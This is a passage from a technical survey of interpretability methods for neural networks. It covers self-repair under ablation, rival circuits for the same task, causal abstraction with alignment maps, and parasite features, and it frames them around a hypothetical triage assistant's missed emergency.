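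Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three name movers lowers the average margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss, as their direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Following the 2015 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, we can measure what the name movers did in the original run by removing them while holding other variables at their actual values, so that the backups can't change. Gong and colleagues ran essentially this test by removing the name movers and freezing the eight backups at their original outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so removing the name movers alone had understated their contribution. But a margin of roughly 1.7 remained, so the model would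 still have preferred "Mary" on average. On this evidence, the name movers are causes of the size of the margin, but not of the model's preference for "Mary".

### Backups or counterweights?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair usually doesn't come from "backup" components that wait until another component fails. They asked four language models whether simple statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. They then varied how strongly they intervened on these neurons and measured how other components responded.

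The components' responses were close to straight lines, whereas a component that switches on after a failure should stay flat until the dose reaches some threshold. Of the 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these, which Ahmad and colleagues call *counterweights*, opposed the main neurons' signal. A counterweight opposes the signal in every normal run, so when researchers remove the signal, the opposition disappears too and the output falls less than expected. The network appears to have repaired itself, although no component has changed its function.

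A true backup did not cause the original result, just as a second fire does not destroy a house that the first has already burned down. A counterweight was already opposing the result in the original run, so it belongs in an account of that run's causes. The results come from a single task with one-word answers, and the straight lines hold only for doses within the natural range. However, seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test in GPT-2 small's name task also behaved as counterweights. Gong and colleagues' own numbers also fit a gradual picture, since the eight backups were already contributing 0.57 before anyone removed the name movers.

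*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that self-repair also occurs when researchers store the weights of certain heads at low precision, which degrades the heads but leaves them active. Self-repair is therefore not just an artefact of setting activations to zero. With ten heads ablated in the larger GPT-2 XL, other components' responses supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares ablations in a vision model with disturbances of equal size that are unrelated to what the ablated block computed. It finds that compensation depends on the block's content, so self-repair does not seem to be just a reaction to the size of a disturbance.

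In 2024, Mueller noted that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of several components usually add up, so each has a measurable share. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a closer case in a language model with specially designed layers. Ablating a single unit changed the model's predictions by a negligible amount, less than 0.001 nats, but ablating a whole block did more damage than the individual effects would suggest. The paper attributes this to redundancy and recommends removing a feature's *direction*, the pattern by which many units jointly carry it, so that no copies remain.

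### The cost of testing combinations

The only guaranteed way to find every redundant cause is to test every combination of parts. A set of n parts has 2ⁿ subsets, so adding a part doubles the number of tests. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, few enough to test on modest hardware. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, and modern models have far more parts.

Testing only pairs of those 144 heads would take 10,296 ablations and would miss any effect that appears only when three or more heads are ablated together. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which adds one part at a time to the ablated set, and also suggests injecting activations into runs where they are absent. In an OR gate, injecting either input produces the behaviour, so n tests can reveal n redundant causes without testing combinations.

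Gong and colleagues avoid the full search by starting from parts they already know to be important. They measure the effect of ablating each remaining head twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This takes 284 evaluations for the 141 remaining heads. If we pick one of the eight known backups and one other head at random, this method ranks the backup higher 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that uses only the intact model. They also prove that methods that use only the intact model cannot always tell a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant part, because the two can be identical in their activation, in the output's sensitivity to them, and in the effect of ablating them.

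The evidence outside this one circuit is weaker. The ranking agreed with an independent measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four mechanisms, but the average correlation was only about 0.12. The method also needs a known starting set. If two neurons perfectly overdetermine an output, intervening on either one alone shows no effect, so neither can be identified as a starting point.

A failed patch in the triage assistant doesn't prove that investigators have the wrong activations, because the network may contain redundant copies of the real alarm, of which they patched only one.

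### Twelve neurons that mattered

Redundancy can make an important part look irrelevant. Ablation can also make a part seem more relevant to a particular answer than it is. Yavuz (2026) demonstrates this in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and ten questions about capital cities. Each question offered two options, such as A for Paris and B for Stockholm. Yavuz measured the margin between the logits for the correct and incorrect letters and chose 12 neurons for each question, mostly by how much zeroing them would reduce that margin.

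Setting all 12 to zero cut the margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. The effects of the individual neurons were almost perfectly additive, and the pattern held for rephrased questions. Zeroing the neurons Yavuz had chosen on the first ten questions still cut the margin by 24 per cent on ten new ones. Many researchers would take this as good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

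Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values on other capital questions. The margin barely moved, whether the other question had the same correct letter or the opposite one. Replacing the activations with an average over other questions had no effect either. The activations were nearly constant, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical variation between questions of 0.12, so zeroing them had moved them about twenty times further than they normally vary.

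The neurons were causes in the sense that the model's confidence depended on them, much as a forest fire depends on oxygen. But the results don't indicate that they carried information about Paris or any other answer. Their activations were almost the same in the run where the model got a capital wrong and the run where it got another right, so they help little in explaining the difference.

The random-neuron control tests whether the chosen neurons matter more than others, so neurons that carry the name of the city and neurons that supply a steady signal to every answer will both pass. Swapping in values from another question separates the two, because it changes the content and keeps everything else as similar as possible. In a second experiment, on questions that require two steps of reasoning, Yavuz found neurons for which such swaps did disrupt the answer, so not every group of neurons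 fails this control.

A swap can reveal only content that differs between the two inputs. All of Yavuz's questions were about capitals and asked for a letter, so the swaps could not show whether the 12 neurons carried the information that the question was about a capital or that the answer should be a letter. Yavuz therefore claims only to have found no evidence that the neurons carried content specific to the questions tested.

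The same control would strengthen the test of the triage assistant. After patching in the "alarm" activations from a recognised emergency, investigators should repeat the patch with activations from a routine message of similar length and wording. If the assistant escalates after both patches, overwriting that part of the network is enough to trigger an escalation, even without activations from an emergency. If it escalates only after the emergency patch, investigators have better grounds for calling those activations an alarm. They would still need to try several emergencies, because two messages can differ in many ways besides urgency.

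## Is there only one circuit behind a behaviour?

Patching can show that a few neurons or attention heads affect an output. Researchers usually want a fuller explanation that identifies the circuit, meaning the parts of the network that carry out a behaviour and the connections between them. They often write about "the" circuit for a task. If the triage assistant has only one circuit for escalating emergencies, investigators who find it know where to look when the assistant fails to escalate an emergency. But if several circuits pass the same tests, the component they blame may depend on which circuit they happened to find.

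### What makes something a circuit?

We can draw a network as a graph whose nodes are components, such as neurons or attention heads. An edge runs from one component to another that takes its output as input. A circuit is a part of this graph that connects the input to the output and supposedly carries out a given behaviour.

Researchers test a circuit by keeping the normal activations on its edges and replacing those on all other edges. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use four measures in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

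| Measure | What researchers compute | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | How far the circuit's output probabilities are from the full network's | Near 0 |
| Sufficiency | Accuracy when only the circuit's edges work normally | Near the full network's accuracy |
| Necessity | Accuracy when every edge except the circuit's works normally | Near 0 |
| Minimality | The circuit's share of the network's edges | Small |

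Many papers use "faithful" more loosely, for any circuit that performs about as well as the full network. Such a circuit can still make its mistakes on different inputs from the network, even if both are right 90 per cent of the time.

The scores also depend on how the test treats the rest of the network. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any component in the circuit, not only the edges that the search selected. Makou and colleagues found that this could raise the accuracy of a set of edges by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit that looks nearly complete may therefore rely on many connections that the search did not select.

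### Every explanation of a tiny network

In a large network, nobody can check all the possible circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough that they could check every circuit. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

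To explain a behaviour, researchers can find a circuit and then work out what its parts do, or start with an algorithm and then look for the neurons that carry it out. Méloux and colleagues tried both approaches.

For the circuit-first search, they ran every possible circuit with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. An interpretation was consistent if converting each neuron's inputs to 0s and 1s and then applying its gate gave the same value as computing the neuron's activation and then converting that. On average, each of the 85 circuits had 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of about 45,500.

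One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we treat anything above 0.3 as a 1, but AND if we raise the cut-off to 0.7. Each additional neuron can multiply the number of combinations of interpretations, although many of these do not fit the next layer.

For the algorithm-first search, Méloux and colleagues looked for neurons that could represent each intermediate step of two algorithms for XOR. They scored each match by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of matched interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. They found 159 matches with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

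These totals overstate the number of real rival explanations. For another XOR network, the paper lists every match. One algorithm has a step for "A or B", and another has a step for "neither A nor B" in the same neuron. These are the same explanation with 0 and 1 swapped. The circuit count may also include small circuits with a few harmless connections added, because a circuit did not have to be minimal to be counted.

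But some of the disagreement is real. In the same list, either of two first-layer neurons can stand for "A or B". An engineer asked which neuron checks whether at least one input is on could name either, and either answer would pass the test. Rerunning the network shows what each neuron does to a given output, but it doesn't settle what the neuron's job is. This doubt affects investigators directly, because when they say that the alarm failed, they are blaming a component for not doing its job.

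### Do larger networks have fewer explanations?

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on networks with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. Among the networks where they found any explanation, the median number of explanations rose with layer size, from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match to an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit-first numbers are lower bounds, because they only had time to test circuits that left out at least 30 per cent of the network.

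Training a network on more tasks had the opposite effect. They trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute up to six logic gates at once. The number of explanations per gate fell significantly as gates were added, up to four, and did not change significantly after that. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so this gives some reason to hope that they have fewer alternative explanations. The levelling-off after four gates makes that less certain, though we can't infer much about language models from either result.

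Networks trained more strictly, with noise added to their inputs, still had many explanations. The number of circuits roughly halved, from 52.3 to 28.6 on average, but the number of interpretations per circuit rose from about 2,270 to 16,400. Untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a logic gate also had several explanations.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in the MNIST dataset. It was too big to search completely, so they cut it in two and searched only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these. The whole network therefore has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

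### Flipping an answer in three language models

Yavuz applied exhaustive testing to language models by restricting it to 12 neurons at a time. The first of two studies was the capital-city experiment described earlier. The second tested Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B on two-step questions. For example, when asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to identify Simba and then answer "Scar".

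For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and patched in their activations from the simpler question of who the main character is. The answer "flips" if the model then prefers "Simba" to "Scar". Across the three models, the answer flipped in 28 of 32 cases, and never with 12 random neurons. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

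Two subsets with no neuron in common each flipped the answer for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. Such pairs were more common when the correct answer had led by less than 4 logits (13 of 15 cases) than when it had led by more (4 of 13).

The link with confidence is exploratory. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at the results for Qwen, and the questions differ in more than the model's confidence. Yavuz also judged the separate subsets by their logits, without checking that the model would write the other answer. Patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the lead by a large amount, so part of the effect is plain disruption.

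Still, we should expect a link with confidence if the neurons work somewhat like voters. If a committee passes a motion by 6 votes to 5, any one of the six supporters could have defeated it by switching sides. If the vote is 11 to 0, six members would have to switch, and any two groups of six must have a member in common. The neurons Yavuz studied fit this picture fairly well, since the effect of a subset was close to a scaled-down sum of its members' effects.

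Changing either subset was enough to change the answer, so the original answer depended on both, and each passes the but-for test. The two subsets are therefore not redundant. If a wrong answer wins by a small margin, there may be many small groups of neurons like this, each a but-for cause of the error. An investigator who names only one of them is making a choice that the experiment didn't require.

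### Two circuits with few edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival circuits in GPT-2 small using the task about Mary and John, in which the model must name the person who receives the drink. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. Their test was strict because it set every edge outside the circuit to zero.

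The researchers found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both chose the right name every time. The two circuits shared only 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges, or 4.1 per cent. Across 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. The researchers found similar pairs for eight other tasks, including completing code documentation.

The overlap in *components* was much higher, at 64 per cent. But each circuit used around 70 per cent of the network's components, so two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54 per cent. An investigator therefore learns very little from finding that an attention head belongs to one of these circuits, because most heads do.

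Chen and colleagues started from the edges common to many circuits and found a path of three edges that by itself gave the right name 86.7 per cent of the time. When they removed these edges from the circuits they had found, average accuracy fell to 52.3 per cent, about the same as guessing between two names. When they excluded the three edges from the search, they found no circuit with an accuracy above 80 per cent. They found such circuits only after splitting the task in two, according to whether the sentence first mentions the person who gives the object or the person who receives it.

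Removing any one of the three edges from the full network left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31 per cent. Someone who tested the edges one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

Chen and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their conclusion that several mechanisms are already active side by side when the network runs normally.

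If the two circuits were independent mechanisms, disabling one would leave the other able to do the task. But when the researchers disabled the first circuit, the rest of the network scored 46.2 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, although it still contained 93 per cent of the second circuit's edges. Either the second circuit needs the missing 96 edges, or other parts of the network interfere with it. The experiment shows that the second circuit *can* do the task when everything else is disabled, but not that it does so in an ordinary run.

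### The argument from counting

Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that such pairs should exist. It has four steps:

1. Treat each edge as adding a fixed amount to each of the network's output scores, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions.
2. Divide the range of possible scores into small boxes. Two circuits in the same box have nearly the same effect.
3. Count the circuits. If there are more circuits than boxes, at least two must share a box. If a box holds enough circuits, they can't all be close variants of one another, so two of them must have few edges in common.
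4. If the network's preferred answer leads by a wide enough margin, small differences in the scores don't change the answer, and both circuits give the same one.

The proof's steps are valid, but they need strong assumptions. An edge's contribution must stay roughly the same whichever other edges are present. That is plausible for small changes to a network, but these circuits leave out about 96 per cent of its edges. The proof also ignores the layers that rescale activations, and it assumes that each circuit's scores stay close to the full network's. Counting can show only that two circuits match each other, so with this last assumption the proof assumes much of what it is supposed to establish.

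The proof also requires more circuits than boxes, which is hard to satisfy. It uses a simplified graph in which GPT-2 small has 156 removable edges, which gives at most about 6 × 10⁴⁵ circuits of any one size. If we look at one score per prompt and divide its range into only ten intervals, 46 prompts already give 10⁴⁶ boxes. That is more than the number of circuits, so the guarantee no longer holds. The experiments show that rival circuits can still exist, but the proof doesn't explain why they exist for tasks with hundreds of prompts.

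### Are different circuits interchangeable?

Two papers from 2026 seem to give opposite answers. Makou and colleagues find that circuits with different edges do the same thing. Mahale, in *Explanation Multiplicity*, finds that such circuits do different things, and presents this as a reply to Makou and colleagues.

Makou and colleagues gave five Pythia language models lists of random words in which a five-word phrase appears twice. The models had to predict the word that followed the phrase the first time. The researchers varied how common the words were and extracted 75 circuits with a method that removes an edge if doing so barely changes the output.

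The circuits looked different, with only 21 to 27 per cent of the edges in the largest model appearing in all three circuits extracted from words of the same frequency. But a circuit extracted from one sample of prompts worked just as well on another. Edges that seemed specific to one kind of word, such as rare words, raised accuracy on other words by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on that kind. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

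Mahale returned to GPT-2 small and the task with two names to test whether two competent analysts would report the same thing. The study varied seven choices an analyst must make, including the search method, the replacement values and the measure of success. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers matter most and how many components are involved. A company might file this kind of statement under the European Union's AI Act.

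The statements differed for 73.2 per cent of pairs. The most common statement (41.1 per cent of the total) placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5 per cent) in the late layers. Among circuits of equal size, with size left out of the statement, the statements still gave different layers for 27.1 per cent of pairs.

| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
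| What varied | Word frequency and the sample of prompts | Seven choices about the analysis |
| Edge overlap | 37 to 79 per cent on average | 4 per cent for the median pair |
| Circuit accuracy | At least 80 per cent of the full model's, in the four larger models | From 51 to 95 per cent, depending on size |
| Main comparison of function | Accuracy on each other's prompts | Whether circuits are right on the same prompts |

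Mahale's case against interchangeable circuits relies on the last row. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on a prompt 60 per cent of the time, almost exactly what we would expect if their mistakes were unrelated. But a third of the circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest ones were right about 51 per cent of the time. Circuits that are close to guessing will often disagree, so their disagreement tells us little about circuits that can do the task.

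The larger circuits were 95 per cent accurate and agreed on 92 per cent of prompts. Circuits with unrelated mistakes would agree on about 90.5 per cent (0.95² + 0.05²), so this result is weak evidence either way.

The same arithmetic weakens one of Makou and colleagues' results. They report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of individual prompts in the four larger models. Average accuracy in those models was 88 to 96 per cent, so circuits with unrelated mistakes would agree on about 79 to 92 per cent, and the reported agreement doesn't show that the circuits fail on the same prompts. It does support the paper's claim that word frequency makes no difference, because pairs of circuits from different frequencies agreed at least as often as pairs from the same frequency.

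The two papers are therefore compatible. Circuits found with one method and a fixed standard of quality can look different yet be equally good at a task, while analysts who use different defensible methods can end up with circuits that differ in their location, their quality and the prompts they get right. Mahale's result is more worrying for failure investigations, because two experts could blame opposite ends of the same network. A partial remedy, based on Makou and colleagues' result, is to extract several circuits and blame only the edges that keep appearing.

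### Several mechanisms in one task

A network can also have different circuits because it does the task in more than one way. Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect this by training small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on a task with two rules. The model had to copy a word from the prompt after one cue, and ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table after another. In six of the trained models, ablations confirmed that the model used different components for the two rules.

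The circuits for the two rules shared 21 per cent of their edges, compared with 79 per cent for repeated searches on one rule. Edges specific to one rule didn't help at all with the other. So the tests can find separate mechanisms when they exist, which makes it more credible that differences in word frequency didn't produce separate mechanisms.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary language models have separate mechanisms too. Franco and colleagues, cited by Makou and colleagues, found that prompts for the two-name task fall into families with systematically different circuits. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the three-edge path became avoidable once they split the task by word order.

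A single circuit extracted from a mixed set of prompts may therefore misdescribe how the model processed the prompt that failed. The triage assistant might recognise a heart attack through one set of components and a poisoned child through another. A general circuit for "escalating emergencies" could include both sets, so if the assistant missed a heart attack, investigators could blame a component that plays no part in recognising heart attacks.

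### Is the network redundant, or is the method ambiguous?

Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons why two analysts find different circuits. The search may be unstable and return different edges each time. Several circuits may pass the same test even though the network mainly uses one of them. Or the network may be redundant, with two routes that can each produce the behaviour. Only redundancy is a fact about how the network works. Makou and colleagues say that most of their results fit either of the last two explanations, and that researchers would need targeted ablations of several circuits to confirm redundancy.

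Suppose one analyst's circuit for escalation runs through attention head P, and another's runs through head Q. The analysts can disable each head alone and then both in the full network, each time running a message that the assistant normally escalates.

| P disabled | Q disabled | Both disabled | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalates | Escalates | Does not escalate | Redundancy: either head is enough |
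| Does not escalate | Escalates | Does not escalate | The network relies on P, and Q's circuit works only in isolation |
| Does not escalate | Does not escalate | Does not escalate | The network needs both heads, so neither circuit is complete |
| Escalates | Escalates | Escalates | The network has another route, or neither head matters |

If the heads are redundant, a missed emergency means that both routes failed or something blocked both, so blaming only P is incomplete. If the network relies on P, blaming Q would be a mistake, even though Q belongs to a circuit that passed its tests.

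Makou and colleagues' necessity results count against full redundancy in their copying task. Disabling a circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to less than half a per cent in the other six. If the network had contained a second, separate route, it should have kept working.

These experiments mostly explain successes. Chen and colleagues kept only prompts that GPT-2 small answered correctly, and Yavuz kept only questions that the model got right. A circuit that scores well on such prompts may give the right answer to the message that the triage assistant got wrong, in which case it leaves out whatever caused the error. Investigators should therefore run a proposed circuit on that message. If the circuit doesn't reproduce the error, they have no grounds for attributing the error to any of its components.

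## Can a network be matched to one algorithm?

Even an undisputed circuit shows only which components matter, not what steps they carry out. In the missed emergency, the blame depends on whether the instruction blocks the alarm's signal or makes the network skip the alarm. Each possibility is a small algorithm that gives the same answer as the assistant on every input, so the investigators need a standard for deciding which one the network carries out.

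The usual standard is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the two respond alike to matching interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents this as a theoretical foundation for interpretability, meant to separate faithful simplifications of a network from "just-so" stories. It treats ablation, activation patching and several other techniques as special cases. To apply the standard, researchers need a translation between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations, and a flexible enough translation can make the wrong algorithm fit.

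### Swapping one step between two runs

The earlier task was to check whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. One algorithm for it sets L to 1 if the first pair matches and R to 1 if the second pair matches, and outputs "yes" if L = R.

Suppose researchers have trained a network to do this task and want to know whether it computes L along the way. They can test this as follows:

1. Choose two inputs, called the base and the source. Let the base be circle-circle and star-square, so that L = 1, R = 0 and the answer is "no". Let the source be circle-star and square-square, so that L = 0, R = 1 and the answer is again "no".
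2. Run the algorithm on the base, but set L to its value from the source, which is 0. Now L and R are both 0, so the answer becomes "yes".
3. Run the network on the source and save the activations that supposedly stand for L.
4. Run the network on the base, overwrite those activations with the saved ones, and let the later layers finish.
5. Check whether the network also answers "yes".

The network outputs "no" for both inputs without intervention, and copying *all* the source's activations would also produce "no". A "yes" therefore suggests that the researchers changed L but not R.

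Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention and repeat it for thousands of pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. For a yes-or-no task, guessing would score about 50 per cent.

### Learning the alignment map

In step 3, the researchers need an alignment map that specifies which activations stand for L. The simplest kind lists neurons, but networks often spread a concept over many neurons, each of which also helps encode other concepts.

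Suppose two neurons have activations *a* and *b*, and the network stores L in their sum and something unrelated in their difference. Swapping *a* or *b* alone would disturb both the sum and the difference. Instead, the researchers convert the activations into new coordinates, *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, swap only the sum, and convert back. If the base has *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, and the sum in the source is 8, the result is *a* = 5 and *b* = 3. The sum is now 8 and the difference is still 2.

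An alignment map converts all of a layer's activations into an equal number of new coordinates and assigns some of them to each variable in the algorithm. The conversion has to be reversible so that researchers can change the coordinates, convert them back into activations, and run the rest of the network.

| Kind of map | New coordinates | What it assumes about the network |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The neurons themselves | Each variable has its own neurons |
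| Linear, including rotations | Weighted sums of neurons | Each variable has its own directions |
| Nonlinear | Any reversible function of the neurons | Nothing about how the network encodes variables |

Distributed alignment search learns the map from examples. Researchers freeze the network's weights, decide how many coordinates each variable gets, and start with a random map. They make a batch of swaps, measure how far the network's outputs are from the algorithm's, and adjust the map to reduce the difference. After many rounds, they measure interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

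The search scores each map by how closely it makes the network behave like the proposed algorithm. A high score can mean that the search has found L in the network, or that it has built a map that makes the network act as if it computed L. The second becomes more likely as the map becomes more flexible.

### With unrestricted maps, every algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that does the task, with an accuracy of 100 per cent. The theorem has five conditions:

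1. The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
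5. The network does the task correctly.

The paper proves that transformers with random weights meet the second condition with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. The fifth condition requires only that the network and the algorithm agree when nobody intervenes, because we can define the task as whatever the network does, mistakes included. Both algorithms for the triage assistant meet this condition. If the other conditions hold, the instruction blocks the alarm's signal under one map, the network never checks the alarm under another, and both maps get perfect scores.

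The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Since different inputs produce different activations, a layer's activations identify the input. The map can therefore write a number that identifies the input into every new coordinate. There are enough real numbers for this because the inputs are countable. Every new coordinate, including the one for L, then contains all the information needed to work out L.

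Suppose the base is input 3 and the source is input 7. After the swap, the coordinate for L identifies input 7 and the remaining coordinates identify input 3. No ordinary run produces this combination, so the map can convert it back into any unused activations. We can work out from the two numbers that the algorithm would output "yes". By the third condition, some activations make the later layers output "yes", and small changes to them don't change the output, so there are infinitely many to choose from. The map assigns one of them to this combination and a different one to every other combination that should give "yes".

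Such a map contains the algorithm's answer to every possible swap, and the network contributes only its ability to output "yes" and "no". Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from a limited number of examples.

### Matching networks that can't do the task

To see what researchers could learn in practice, Sutter and colleagues ran distributed alignment search with small reversible neural networks as nonlinear maps. They first trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons to compare two pairs of objects, which it did with over 99 per cent accuracy. With linear maps, the match with L and R was good in the early layers and much worse in the third, as earlier researchers had found. With nonlinear maps, the match was nearly perfect in all three layers. The nonlinear results therefore give no evidence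 about where the network computes L and R, whereas the linear results suggest that it computes them early and then merges them.

They also tried networks that had never learned the task, and one with random weights reached over 80 per cent with the most flexible map. For language models, they used sentences like the one about Mary and John, in which the model must name the recipient. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records which of the two names the sentence repeats. They tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learn the task, but all four sizes matched the algorithm perfectly with random weights. After training, the two smaller models still could not do the task but also matched the algorithm, though less accurately than with random weights.

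These networks violate the theorem's fifth condition, so the problem also arises where the theorem does not apply. A model with random weights has no procedure for working out who receives a gift. But its activations still contain the whole sentence in scrambled form, and its later layers will output either name if their input is changed in the right way. The map worked out the recipient from the activations and made the change that produced that name.

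One alternative algorithm for the task with two pairs, which copies the first object and does all the comparisons at the end, was harder to match. No map scored much above 50 per cent on it, even though the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists. A nonlinear map trained on only 1,000 swaps scored over 99 per cent on those same swaps, but one trained on 1.28 million stayed below 55 per cent even on its training data. The researchers suggest that the reversible networks were too small to learn so complicated a function. A particular search can therefore fail to find a perfect map even when one exists, although a larger map might succeed.

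One obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. The largest Pythia model starts to learn the naming task after about 3,000 training steps, and the score for linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability. The most flexible map, by contrast, matched the model almost perfectly at every stage, even before training. Sutter and colleagues find this contrast suggestive but say that it does not formally justify preferring linear maps. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they too may have computed part of the answer themselves.

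But linear maps may miss variables that a network represents as curves. Other researchers have found, for example, that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. The dilemma in the paper's title is that more flexible maps, which could capture such variables, can also make the network appear to do things it doesn't do.

### An unused feature that seems to control the verb

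Linear maps can still mislead, even though they can't store a list of answers. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how with an example from English grammar. A verb agrees with its subject in number ("the key is", "the keys are") but not in gender. Suppose one layer of a language model has two axes. The first, *g*, is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and nothing later in the network uses it for the verb. The second, *n*, sets the verb's number, with positive values favouring a plural verb and negative values a singular one.

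A base sentence with a masculine subject and a neutral value of *n* is at (*g*, *n*) = (−1, 0), and a source sentence with a feminine subject and the same *n* is at (1, 0). Swapping *g* alone moves the base to (1, 0), which doesn't affect the verb. Swapping *n* alone changes nothing, because *n* is 0 in both sentences.

We now rotate the axes by 45 degrees. The new coordinates are *u* = (*g* + *n*)/√2 and *v* = (*n* − *g*)/√2, so *g* = (*u* − *v*)/√2 and *n* = (*u* + *v*)/√2. We take *u* from the source and keep *v* from the base.

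| | *g* | *n* | *u* | *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source (feminine) | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Base (masculine) | −1 | 0 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Base after swapping *u* | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The base moves to (0, 1), and the model favours a plural verb. The opposite swap, from the masculine sentence into the feminine one, gives (0, −1), and the model favours a singular verb. A swap between two sentences of the same gender changes nothing. Anyone who labelled *u* "gender" would conclude that the subject's gender controls the verb.

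The problem of the co-occurring factor also arises inside the network. Gender is present in the activations but does not help to produce the verb. The swap changes gender and verb number together, just as GPT-4o fixed the typos in a film review while changing its first letter, so the effect of changing number gets credited to gender. Anxiety and poor sleep usually appeared together in the log of missed emergencies, but these sentences do not link gender to number. The alignment map creates that link, so collecting more sentences of the same kind would not remove it.

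More general linear maps make this easier. Every swap of one coordinate measures the difference between source and base along one direction, *r*, and then moves the base along a direction *w* in proportion:

new position = base + (*r* · (source − base)) *w*

In a rotation, *r* and *w* must be equal. In the example both are (1, 1)/√2, and a difference of 2 in gender changes number by only 1. A general linear map can read along *r* = (1, 0) and write along *w* = (1, 10). The same swap then adds 2 × (1, 10) and moves the base to (1, 20). By choosing *w*, we can make a small difference in gender produce an arbitrarily large change in the verb.

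Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that a linear map can produce one whenever a layer has one direction that separates the inputs into two groups by some feature and another direction that controls the output. The proof assumes that the gap between the groups is large enough relative to the spread within each. Rotations can also produce parasite features, but under stricter conditions because they cannot amplify.

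### Parasite features in real models

To test whether this happens in practice, the researchers trained maps on sentences such as "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", with "is" as the target after masculine subjects and "are" after feminine ones. Each map rotated the layer and then applied a general linear map to two of the new coordinates, which made it only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

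The maps worked on new sentences in Pythia-1B and Qwen2-1.5B. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, a swap using these maps multiplied the odds of the target verb over the other verb by about 17, compared with about 8 using a pure rotation. In GPT-2 medium, pure rotations did as well as the more flexible maps, multiplying the odds by about 12. So even pure rotations, the strictest maps in common use, may find parasite features.

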